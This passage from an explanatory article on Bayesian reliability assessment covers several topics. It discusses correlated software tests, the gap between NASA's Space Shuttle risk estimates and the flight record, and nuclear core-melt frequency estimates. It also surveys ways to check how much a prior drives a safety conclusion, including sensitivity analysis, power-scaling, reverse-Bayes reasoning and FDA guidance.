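The calculation doesn't require anyone to believe in this particular arrangement. It uses the figure of 1 in 27,500 because that gives the worst result after 100,000 tests. The method is conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the least favourable posterior that the stated beliefs allow. An assessor who wants the lower figure has to give a reason for it beyond "no worse than the old system".

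A factor of three may not change many decisions, and Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers only as illustrations. The gap is much larger when the assessor has some doubt about the improvement. With 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, the worst-case figure after 100,000 clean tests is 1.14 × 10⁻⁴, about 13 times the simple update. More testing can never bring it below 0.86 × 10⁻⁴, because the new system might be worse in the very cases where the old one was excellent, so the assessor has no guarantee that the new one could be excellent too. Littlewood and colleagues accept that such results may be too pessimistic to use directly, and suggest using them to check how much an assessor assumes in making a more optimistic argument.

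Some doubt is usually reasonable, because a new component can be more reliable than the old one by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable if that specification is wrong. Littlewood and colleagues believe their results also apply when engineers move an unchanged system to a setting they consider no more demanding. The Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that its new conditions were no harsher.

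### Doubts about independence

The independence assumption behind these calculations can fail in several ways. Inputs that cause failures may arrive together, as when an aircraft flies through bad weather, or one failure may corrupt the software's memory and lead to more. Successes can also come together, since the test inputs may all be easy or the checking program may be missing failures.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model with one extra parameter, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the ordinary failure probability, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99%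 chance of passing the first test. If it does, it passes all the others too, so a million passed tests are no better evidence than one.

In one example, assessors give a 5% probability to clustering and another 5% to the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. Allowing for alternation makes no visible difference when no failures occur. Allowing for clustering has little effect at first, but as failure-free tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessors' beliefs peaks and then falls towards zero.

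A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), gives a formula that shows how this happens. Suppose an assessor starts out 75% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The table gives the worst-case confidence with and without a 5% doubt about clustering.

| Failure-free tests | Independence certain | 5% doubt about clustering |
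|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Even a good system, one that fails independently and on average once in 100,000 uses, has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. But if every test result repeats the first, a system is almost as likely to pass all 300,000 tests as to pass one. A long enough run of passes therefore makes repeated results the more likely explanation, even if the assessor originally thought that a good system with independent failures was most likely.

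Confidence falls so steeply here because the worst case puts every good system at exactly 1 in 100,000. If the prior also covers much better systems, confidence falls more slowly, but Salako and Zhao prove that it still tends to zero. The exception is a prior that gives some probability to perfection, because a perfect system also passes every test. An assessor who gives 70% to perfection and 5% to clustering ends up with a worst-case confidence of about 93%, however long the testing goes on.

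Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound an assessor reports. Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 clean tests of software that cannot be free of faults. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, the worst-case 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a 0.35% doubt about clustering, the bound is 0.1, roughly 2,000 times higher.

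The jump in that comparison comes from demanding 99% confidence. The tests have reduced the probability of the good systems and left the doubt almost unchanged, so the doubt now makes up more than 1% of the remaining probability, and no small bound can reach 99% confidence. If the assessor asks for 97% instead, and starts out 70% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives bounds of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ without the doubt and 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ with it. The example shows that a claim at 99% confidence may require the assessor to rule out clustering almost completely, but it does not show that assuming independence typically causes a 2,000-fold error.

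A clean record can even support less confidence than a record with a few failures. A clean record is consistent with every test repeating the first result, but a single failure among many successes rules that out. Milder clustering could still explain the mixed record, though a long run of later successes is evidence against that too. Salako and Zhao apply this to an assessor who wants to show that a self-driving car has fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. As the miles accumulate, the worst-case confidence eventually declines if there are no failures, but can approach certainty if there are a few.

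However, each failure greatly increases the distance the cars must drive to support the claim, and a record with failures gains its advantage over a clean one only after a very long run. A few isolated failures may also leave an assessor who strongly suspected clustering from the start with a worst-case confidence of zero, no matter how many successes follow.

Independence is easier to defend for a system that acts rarely and returns to the same state between uses, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. For other systems, as with the GPS jammer, more tests of the same kind will not reveal a flaw in the testing, so the assessor needs separate evidence about the quality of the testing. Engineers can plant known faults to see whether the checking program catches them, and compare the test inputs with records of real use.

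## Engineering cases: the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineers cannot fly a spacecraft or run a reactor thousands of times to count the failures, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of components and the sequences of failures that could lead to one. Where a component has no useful record, analysts ask experts to estimate its failure probability. That estimate serves as a prior, even if nobody writes down a distribution. NASA and the nuclear industry produced many such estimates, and later experience showed that some were far off.

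### Apollo's pessimistic estimates

NASA's first large error in estimating risk was to be too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, General Electric put the chance of landing a man on the moon at less than 5%. According to Bedford and Cooke's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2001), NASA's administrator felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and disbanded the risk assessment effort. Astronauts later landed on the moon in six of seven attempts.

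Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, trace the error to the inputs. Analysts had allowed for uncertainty by choosing deliberately high failure probabilities for the subsystems, and these overestimates compound. If a mission needs 50 subsystems to work and the best estimate is that each has a 1% chance of failing, the mission has about a 61% chance of success. If the analyst enters 5% for each subsystem instead, the calculated chance drops to 8%.

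Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, gives the engineers more of the credit. Jones argues that Apollo succeeded because everyone knew how dangerous it was, especially after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967. If so, the early estimate may have been more accurate for the original plans than the later landings suggest. Both explanations could be true, and nobody can rerun the programme to find out how much each contributed.

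Either way, NASA came to regard such calculations as too pessimistic. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, people at the agency a few years later often quoted failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight without much justification. Jones argues that the lack of risk analysis let NASA accept a dangerous shuttle design with no escape system for the crew. That is plausible, but Jones also describes strong political pressure to cut launch costs, which might have led to the same design.

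### The shuttle's boosters

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle off the ground. In the early risk studies, NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, alongside the limited flight and test records. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that the experts did not have to support this figure with a formal analysis of the system.

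NASA had better evidence available. It needed risk studies because the shuttle was to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that the boosters were the greatest danger and that such rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set this record aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the same range for an early analysis by Wiggins. Air Force reviewers complained that the assigned risk levels had "no quantitative justification at all". A 1983 study for the Air Force, which Benjamin and colleagues list under Weatherwax, put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 35 per launch. NASA's management rejected this estimate in favour of 1 in 100,000.

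In January 1986 a booster seal failed on the shuttle Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, cites a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle had two boosters, so its risk was about twice that of a single rocket.

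NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Their objection to the reference class, the group of past cases from which an analyst takes a base rate, was reasonable because engineers take more care when lives are at stake. But reducing the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000 requires a 2,000-fold improvement, and the officials offered no evidence for one.

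The table compares these figures with later ones. The last row comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA study that used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management, boosters | 1 in 100,000 | Expert opinion |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
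| Weatherwax, boosters | 1 in 35 | Quantitative study |
| Feynman, two mature boosters | About 1 in 25 | Record of earlier rockets |
| Shuttle flights, 1981 to 2011 | About 1 in 68 | Two losses in 135 flights |
| Hamlin, first flight | About 1 in 12 | Risk model built with hindsight |

The figures in the first two rows were expert inputs, not formal priors. An expert input can be more rigid than a prior, because Bayes' rule cannot update a single number stated without any uncertainty.

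Suppose an assessor had instead treated 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 35 as rival hypotheses about the chance of a booster failure on each flight. The first 24 shuttle flights all returned safely. The chance of 24 flights without a booster failure is almost 100% under the first hypothesis and about 50% under the second, so this record only doubled the odds in favour of management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The booster failure on the 25th shuttle flight, Challenger's last, then shifted the odds about 2,900-fold towards 1 in 35. Even an assessor who had started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of management's figure would have ended up slightly favouring 1 in 35.

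That assessor could revise the estimate substantially because the prior gave some probability to high failure rates. A Beta(1, 99999) prior also has an average of 1 in 100,000, but it gives almost no probability to rates near 1 in 35. After the loss of Challenger, its average would have risen only to 1 in 50,000.

### Evidence from near misses

Assessors could learn about the boosters before a disaster happened. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

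Counting Space Shuttle flights with near misses simply as successes discards evidence about the risk of failure. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan showing that a Bayesian analysis of the near misses before Challenger could have produced a much higher estimate of the failure probability.

Feynman used such evidence to make a rough estimate of the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. The engines had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Since engineers had fixed many of the faults, Feynman guessed there might be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, so this came to a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre 1 in 300, and their managers 1 in 100,000. Feynman's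 figure is still a judgement, but readers can see how he reached it and dispute it.

### Formal priors after Challenger

After the accident, NASA began to use formal Bayesian methods. For the Galileo launch, which was delayed until October 1989, statisticians combined shuttle data with failure records from five military rocket programmes. They tried several Bayesian methods, which gave fairly similar central estimates, and put the chance of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 60.

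The methods gave similar central estimates but substantially different uncertainty intervals. For the estimate of 1 in 60, the interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability ran from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. Comparing only the central estimates would hide these differences, which matter to anyone who wants to know how likely a risk as high as 1 in 20 was.

A separate assessment for Galileo gave a median probability of 1 in 78 that the whole shuttle would fail. In 1993 NASA commissioned a Bayesian update that now openly used an earlier assessment as the prior and combined it with new evidence. A fuller assessment in 1995 put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76. Columbia broke up in 2003, and the final record of two losses in 135 flights fits that range well. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more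 shuttles would have been about one in a million.

### Risks that engineers missed or underrated

The estimated risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight is much higher than any figure NASA had accepted at the time. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because engineers had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps after the two accidents, and by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme.

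To see how much engineers had learned from the accidents, Benjamin and colleagues removed that knowledge from the model. They found that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. They attribute the difference to "unknown and underappreciated" risks, such as insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the wing, which later destroyed Columbia.

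The factor of five is uncertain. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every early flight, the shuttle had a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimate is somewhat high. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the factor from a programme that had two accidents, and a programme without any would probably have given a smaller factor.

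Data on other rockets also suggest that a new vehicle's initial risk can be much higher than its known risk. It was about ten times higher for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and about three times higher for the American Atlas. The two were nearly equal for Delta, because engineers had built it from Thor, an older rocket that had failed five times in its first ten launches and exposed many of the faults. Conventional assessments tend to miss these early problems because they describe a mature vehicle, according to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. An assessor who uses a mature system's failure rate as the prior for a new one will tend to underestimate the new system's early risk for the same reason.

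Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin for such risks, which is partly a question of safety policy.

### Reactors: one core melt in 20,000 years

The first modern assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It estimated one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

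Estimates like this rely on multiplying probabilities. In 1966, General Electric reasoned that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail, that each would fail once in 100 years, and that the chance of a catastrophe was therefore one in a million per year. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. In 2011, a single tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima site in Japan. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

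Reviewers soon criticized the Reactor Safety Study. A panel under the physicist Harold Lewis accepted its basic method, including its use of subjective probabilities, but said that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified that type of accident, but Bedford and Cooke say that its probabilities, especially for human error, do not look realistic in hindsight.

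Benjamin and colleagues compare the prediction with the three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, that occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. They also note that the first two accidents happened within 4,000 reactor-years, which gives ten times the predicted rate. The second comparison overstates the rate, because a period that ends with an accident tends to show a high one.

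Even the factor of four is based on very few events, and it depends heavily on which accidents an analyst includes. The table uses the industry's 15,247 reactor-years through the end of 2012 and assumes that accidents occur independently at the predicted rate.

| Accidents included | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 4% |
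| The same, plus three smaller partial melts | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |

The first row suggests that the study was too optimistic, but it is far from proof. The lower rows are less decisive than they look, because the smaller accidents arguably do not match what the study meant by a core melt, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The study's figure was also for American reactors, and only one of these accidents happened in the United States.

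Other comparisons give much larger gaps. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that nuclear events costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as safety analyses had estimated. However, its database covers several kinds of nuclear facility, while the analyses were for reactors.

### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Manufacturers of newer reactors claim far lower risks than the Reactor Safety Study estimated. The French company Areva put the risk of core damage in its EPR design at about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year, and the American company Westinghouse put the risk for its AP1000 at about 5 in 10 million. Officials of India's nuclear power company quoted 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

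Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, asks how probable it is that the true rate is as low as these figures. The basic calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that every reactor has had the same constant accident rate. It starts from a flat prior on that rate. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the rate is below some very small value r is approximately

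(rT)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

where (n+1)! means 1 × 2 × ... × (n+1). With six accidents, counting Fukushima once, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 10 million is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. With eight, it is about 10⁻³¹. Raju prefers the higher count, because each Fukushima reactor also contributed its own years of operation. That is reasonable for an average rate per reactor, but the calculation assumes independent accidents, so six is the safer number here.

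Because several accidents are on record, the choice of a flat prior hardly affects the conclusion. A log-uniform prior raises the answer about 4,600-fold, but only to 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

The assumption that all reactors share one accident rate matters much more. Nearly all the 15,247 reactor-years came from older designs, so a manufacturer can accept that those reactors had accidents and still claim that a new one is far safer. Raju responds with a second model, in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, the probability under this model that the current rate is as low as claimed is about 10⁻¹¹ for the EPR and 10⁻¹² for the AP1000.

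This model needs a prior on the speed of improvement, and Raju assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the early commercial reactors. Areva's figure would require an improvement of more than 500-fold over the historical average of one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years. The prior therefore nearly rules out the manufacturer's claim before the data are considered. Raju acknowledges that the limit affects the numbers, and that a much looser one would allow for very rapid recent progress.

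The model also assumes gradual improvement across the whole industry, while a manufacturer would claim a sudden gain from a new design. Raju's test shows convincingly that reactors have not on average been as safe as these figures imply. It does not rule out a new design that is, but a manufacturer who claims a 500-fold improvement needs strong evidence for it.

### India's record is too short to decide

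India had run its reactors for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, and in 2011 its prime minister called their safety record "impeccable". Raju shows that this record is weak evidence of safety. If Indian reactors had a major accident once in 1,000 reactor-years on average, they would still have had a 67% chance of running for that long without one. An assessor who starts from a flat prior and updates on this record can be only 33% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 reactor-years.

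The choice of prior matters here. With a log-uniform prior running from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, the same record gives 93% confidence instead of 33%. Raju thinks it is better to start from the accident record of the rest of the world and adjust it for any evidence that Indian reactors are safer or less safe.

### The industry's replies

After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies assured the public that such an accident could not happen in their reactors because the design was different. They were right that Chernobyl's design was different, since its reactor's power rose as its cooling water boiled away, but the industry took the argument too far. In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, declared that even a severe core melt with a breached containment could not cause a major radiological disaster in any Western design. Two months later, reactors of an American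 design melted down at Fukushima.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, discuss several other replies. Some specialists say that critics compare the wrong things, because many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. This reply defends the analysts' arithmetic, but it means nobody should quote their figures as the total risk. Others argue that each reactor is unique and that the industry fixes its weaknesses after every accident, so the past record is of little use for predicting future accidents. Three Mile Island, for example, led to realistic control-room simulators and new emergency instructions.

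The evidence partly supports the claim about learning. In a database of 174 accidents, Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate per reactor of events costing more than $20 million dropped significantly after Chernobyl. Since then it has stayed roughly level, at 2 or 3 events a year for every 1,000 reactors. The typical accident also cost less after Three Mile Island, but the most expensive ones became more extreme, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. The industry seems to have become better at preventing ordinary accidents, but there is less evidence that it has become better at preventing the largest ones.

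Some analysts combine engineering judgement with data on lesser incidents. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* bases its formal priors for core melts on engineering judgement. It treats severe accidents as lesser incidents that have escalated, so the lesser ones can help update the estimate. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), one of whom works at a Swiss nuclear plant, similarly recommend checking engineering models against such precursors.

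### When the risk argument itself is wrong

All these assessments depend on an argument that might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem in a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A).

Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second part of the formula is then one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

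A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to support, because it is itself a prior, usually with almost no data behind it. The total would rise to 1 in 10,000 if the reader put this chance at 1 in 10, but the report's figure would hardly change at one in a billion.

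Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in an assessment can mean the true risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room below it and a great deal above. For very high estimates, the correction is downward, so doubts about General Electric's Apollo assessment should have made NASA more hopeful about the moon landing. A small chance of error makes little difference to a middling estimate, such as the 1 in 78 for the shuttle.

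A second, independent argument reduces the danger of relying on a flawed one, because both would have to be wrong. For the Shuttle's boosters, the record of earlier rockets gave NASA a second argument, and it implied a risk thousands of times higher than the experts' figure.

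## Sensitivity analysis: measuring how much the prior contributes

NASA's reviewers could compare the experts' booster estimate with a record of earlier launches. A reviewer without such a record can still measure how much of a conclusion came from the prior by changing the prior and recalculating. This is called sensitivity analysis, and statisticians have developed much of it for medical trials.

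In the examples below, the plant's shutdown system has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, and an assessor who started from a Beta(1, 10000) prior reports 67% confidence that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with the priors of people who would disagree. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) defines two standard ones. The sceptical prior is centred on no difference between the treatments and gives only a small chance, such as 5%, that the new treatment's benefit exceeds what its designers hoped for. The enthusiastic prior is centred on that hoped-for benefit and gives the same small chance that there is no benefit. Analysts can use the sceptical prior to check whether favourable results would convince a sceptic, and the enthusiastic prior to check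 whether disappointing results would make an enthusiast give up on the treatment.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied this to a trial of two drugs for bowel cancer, levamisole and fluorouracil, once 192 patients had died. The treatment was toxic and expensive, so they counted it as worthwhile only if it cut the death rate by at least a quarter.

| Prior | Chance that the treatment helps at all | Chance that it is worthwhile |
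|---|---|---|
| Flat | 99.7% | 78% |
| Sceptical | 98.5% | 35% |
| Enthusiastic | 99.9% | 74% |

Everyone ends up nearly certain that the drugs help, but the sceptic still doubts that they help enough. How much the prior matters therefore depends on the claim, so a report should say which claim it tested.

A clean test record favours safety, so we need to convince the sceptic. The next table applies the idea to the shutdown system, with an enthusiast who starts out 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 and two sceptics who start out 5% sure of it.

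| Prior | Before testing | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast, Beta(1, 29956) | 95% | 95.5% |
| First sceptic, Beta(1, 513) | 5% | 14% |
| Second sceptic, 5% on perfection and the rest uniform | 5% | 98% |

The first sceptic would need about 29,400 successes to reach 95%. The second sceptic is already more confident than the enthusiast, because 1,000 successes rule out nearly all the bad systems in the second sceptic's prior. An assessor who wanted a reassuring answer could choose the second sceptic and truthfully say that the analysis began with 95% doubt. To be useful, a sceptic must have doubts that the test cannot easily dispel, such as expecting the system to fail about once in 1,000 uses.

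### How many tests the prior is worth

A reviewer can also express the prior as an effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry the same information. For a Beta(a, b) prior, this is the number of imaginary trials, a + b. The assessor's Beta(1, 10000) prior contributes about 10,000 imaginary successes, compared with 1,000 real ones, so about 91% of the information in the posterior comes from the prior.

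Satoshi Morita, Peter Thall and Peter Müller gave a more general definition in 2008. As *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* explains, they start from a much vaguer version of the prior and work out how many observations would make it as informative as the original.

A prior can strongly affect the result even when its effective sample size is small. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and Beta(0.01, 0.99) each have an effective sample size of one trial. After 1,000 successes, the first gives 35% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and the second gives 98%. The second prior already gave 91% confidence before the test because it puts most of its probability very close to zero. Checking effective sample size would expose the assessor who invented 10,000 trials but not one who chose this prior.

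### Strengthening the prior and the data in turn

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that software can run automatically. The software raises the prior to a power, leaves the likelihood unchanged and recalculates the posterior. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. The software then does the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or less data.

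Squaring a Beta(1, 10000) prior gives Beta(1, 19999), and taking the square root of the original prior gives Beta(1, 5000.5). Squaring the likelihood of 1,000 successes gives the likelihood of 2,000. The table shows how the assessor's 67% changes. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend powers close to 1, but larger changes make the pattern easier to see.

| Component changed | Power of 0.5 | Unchanged | Power of 2 |
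|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 45% | 67% | 88% |
| Likelihood | 65% | 67% | 70% |

The prior moves the answer far more than the data do. Kallioinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are weak compared with the prior, and give the example of a researcher who expects a rare event about once in 1,000 cases and has seen none in 100. If the prior and the likelihood both moved the answer substantially, that would suggest they conflict, whereas if only the likelihood did, the data would mainly determine the answer.

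The method takes little computation because it usually does not require refitting the model. Most Bayesian software represents the posterior by a few thousand random draws, and the check gives those draws new weights.

In one test, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same reasonable-looking prior. The check flagged the wrist coefficient. Wrists vary much less in size than waists, so the prior had unintentionally pulled that coefficient towards zero. Scaling the prior to each measurement changed the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86.

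However, the check can miss a large effect of the prior when the record contains no failures. Raising a flat prior to any power leaves it flat. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior gets 10% confidence after 1,000 successes, and that figure stays the same however much the software "strengthens" the prior. Doubling the data raises it to 18%, so the result appears to depend mainly on the data. But an assessor who works with the logarithm of the failure probability and takes a flat prior on that scale gets 71% from the same test, and the check detects no problem there either. The check also cannot move the lower cutoff of that prior, because a value with zero probability keeps zero probability at any power.

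Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result means only that the check found no sensitivity of the kind it tests for. They also caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. If an assessor chose a strong prior based on good evidence, the prior may be right as it stands, but the warning is a reason to present that evidence.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

The checks so far start from a prior, but a reviewer can also start from the conclusion and calculate which priors would overturn it. The statistician I. J. Good suggested this in 1950. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes his example of a person who claims to guess random digits by extrasensory perception. If the claim is true, the person always guesses correctly, so each correct guess multiplies the odds that it is true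 by ten. After three correct guesses, anyone who started at worse than 1,000 to 1 against can still think the claim is probably false. After 20, a sceptic has to defend having started at worse than 10²⁰ to 1 against.

Suppose the plant's operator is 95% confident that the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 uses rather than once in 1,000. If those are the only two possibilities, 1,000 uses without a failure multiply the odds of the better rate by about 2.5. Anyone who initially gave the worse rate more than an 11.5% chance would end up less than 95% confident in the better one. To justify 95% confidence, the operator therefore has to show that fewer than about one in nine comparable systems are that bad. Ten earlier systems with no bad ones among them would not be enough, because there would be a 30% chance of seeing no bad ones even if 11.5% of such systems were bad. The operator would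 need about 25 systems to bring that chance below 5%, and would have to know that all 25 were good.

The claim is much stronger if the alternative is a failure probability of 1 in 100. To overturn it, a critic would need prior odds of more than 1,100 to 1 in favour of the worse rate. Those odds would be hard to defend for a system that engineers had designed with ordinary care.

Some statisticians object that this method lets people cheat by choosing whatever prior gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that cheating is not inevitable, because the analyst still has to compare the calculated prior with existing knowledge. In a safety review, the method can expose cheating. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 after 1,000 successes can get it with a Beta(1, 28956) prior, but must then explain why they were already 94.5% confident before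 the first test. Littlewood and Strigini used the same reasoning when they asked what an assessor must already have believed about a million-hour program.

### Why a clean record rarely exposes an optimistic prior

In 1980, George Box proposed a test for when the data might suggest that a prior is wrong. Before any data arrive, the prior implies a probability for every possible result. Box's score is the total probability of all results no more likely than the one that occurred, so a score near zero means the result would have surprised someone who held the prior.

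Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, refined the test to separate a bad prior from a bad model. For independent trials, they first check that the model fits, then apply the test only to the number of events. In one example, the expected count under a Beta(5, 20) prior is about two events in ten trials. Observing nine events gives a score of about 0.0001, a clear conflict, while observing one gives 0.74.

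The test can fail to detect an optimistic prior even when the data point the other way. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer. The specialists interviewed beforehand slightly favoured neutrons, but after 59 deaths the results favoured conventional radiotherapy. The score was still 0.14, which most statisticians would not call a conflict.

The problem is worse for a clean record, because zero failures is the most probable result under any Beta(1, b) prior with b above 1. A clean record therefore always gets the highest possible score of 1. More optimistic priors also predict a clean record better. The assessor's Beta(1, 10000) prior gave it a 91% chance, and a Beta(1, 1000000) prior would have given it 99.9%.

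Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 2,000 uses, five times the claimed limit. It has a 61% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. One failure would give the assessor's prior a score of 0.09, which is too high to trigger a warning, since that usually requires a score below 0.05. Two failures would lower the score to 0.008, but the chance of two or more is only 9%, so this check would miss the excessive optimism about ten times out of eleven.

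The check is much better at catching pessimistic priors than optimistic ones. An assessor with a Beta(10, 990) prior expects about ten failures in 1,000 tests and gives a clean record only about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the check would flag that prior if the record were clean. A reviewer who relied on this check would tend to remove pessimistic priors and keep optimistic ones. Near misses, such as the shuttle's eroded O-rings, and the record of similar systems are more likely than the count of failures to expose an optimistic prior.

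### What the FDA asks drug companies to show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem when a company bases the prior for a new drug trial on earlier studies. The agency's nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), recommends several of these checks.

It asks companies to set out and justify the full prior in the trial protocol, before the trial begins. A company that borrows information from earlier studies should describe each source, list the sources it left out and explain why. The company should also include evidence that gives reason for scepticism and show that it did not pick only favourable studies.

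The company should also measure the prior's influence, for example by calculating its effective sample size across the whole plausible range of results. It should simulate what would happen if the new data conflicted with the prior, including the case where the drug does nothing. It should plan sensitivity analyses with "a range of alternative reasonable choices" of prior, and report the results along with an assessment of any conflict between the prior and the data.

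The guidance shows why this matters with the example of a drug that works in adults and that a company wants to test in children. If the company used the adult results at full strength as the prior, that prior would meet the usual standard for success before any child took part, and it would often outweigh the children's results. The FDA therefore suggests a prior centred on a similar benefit but with more uncertainty. Another option is a mixture of an informative prior and a vague one, which relies less on the adult data if the children's results look different.

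The mixture prior would not help much with a clean safety record. It relies less on old data when new data conflict with them, but a record without failures seldom conflicts with an optimistic prior and would usually shift weight towards the optimistic part of the mixture.

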